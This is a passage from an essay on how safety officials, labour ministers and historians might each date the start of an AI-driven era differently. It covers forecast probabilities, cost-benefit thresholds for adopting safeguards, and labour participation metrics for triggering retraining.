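For safety planning, even the date of the first instance may be too late. If outside audits take two years to set up, and an AI that can do all AI research arrives at the end of 2027, governments would have needed to start by the end of 2025. The point of no return could also come before any change in growth. One solution is to act on a low probability. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, machines that could do every task had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so the choice of probability moved the date by 20 years under the same criterion.

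The probability at which a safeguard becomes worth adopting depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if a dangerous system appeared. It is worth having once the chance of such a system exceeds 5%. If it would prevent only $3 billion of harm, the chance has to exceed 33%. Two officials who accept the same criterion and the same forecast could therefore act many years apart if they disagree about how much harm the safeguard would prevent.

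The ability of the best systems is a poor guide for labour policy. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* reports a survey in which economists considered a scenario of rapid progress, with AI completing years of research in days by 2030. In that scenario, they expected the share of American adults in work or looking for it to fall from 61.9% to 59.3%. The era would surely have begun by the first-instance criterion, but fewer than three adults in a hundred would have left the labour force.

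The second International AI Safety Report says the social impact of a given level of capability depends on "how and where systems are deployed" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*). A labour ministry therefore has to measure jobs and wages directly.

A rule that started worker retraining when labor force participation fell below 60% would work in the economists' rapid scenario. But the retirement of a large generation could also trigger it, and it would miss workers who kept their jobs at half the pay. Using participation among people aged 25 to 54 would avoid the first problem, and adding a measure of earnings would help with the second.

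Historians have the easiest task because they have little need to answer soon. They can wait decades for the growth figures and then backdate the start. But even with a shared purpose, they still disagree about when the industrial revolution began, and can defend dates as far apart as 1600 and 1810.

A safety official who says the era has begun, a labour minister who says it hasn't and a historian who says it is too early to tell may all be right, because each needs the date for a different purpose and so uses a different criterion. They can resolve this kind of disagreement by each saying what the date is for.

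The two safety officials still have to argue about how much harm a dangerous system would do. People also disagree about whether safety needs such an early date at all. Someone who expects AI to change society over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, may think there will usually be time to see a problem and respond, while someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 will think most of that time has gone.

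The purposes can also conflict, because declaring a new era affects how a government spends its limited money and attention. If it follows the historians and waits for faster growth, opponents of safety rules can cite the lack of a declaration as a reason to delay them. If it follows the safety officials, workers may expect help years before many of them lose their jobs to AI, and may take later warnings less seriously.

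The separate dates are least useful if the transition is fast. On the invented timetable that runs three times as fast, use goes from 1% to 10% of the world's people in three years. A retraining programme that takes four years to set up would have to begin before use reached 1% to be ready by 10%. The labour minister would then have to act on forecasts, as the safety officials do, and would face the same argument about probabilities and costs.
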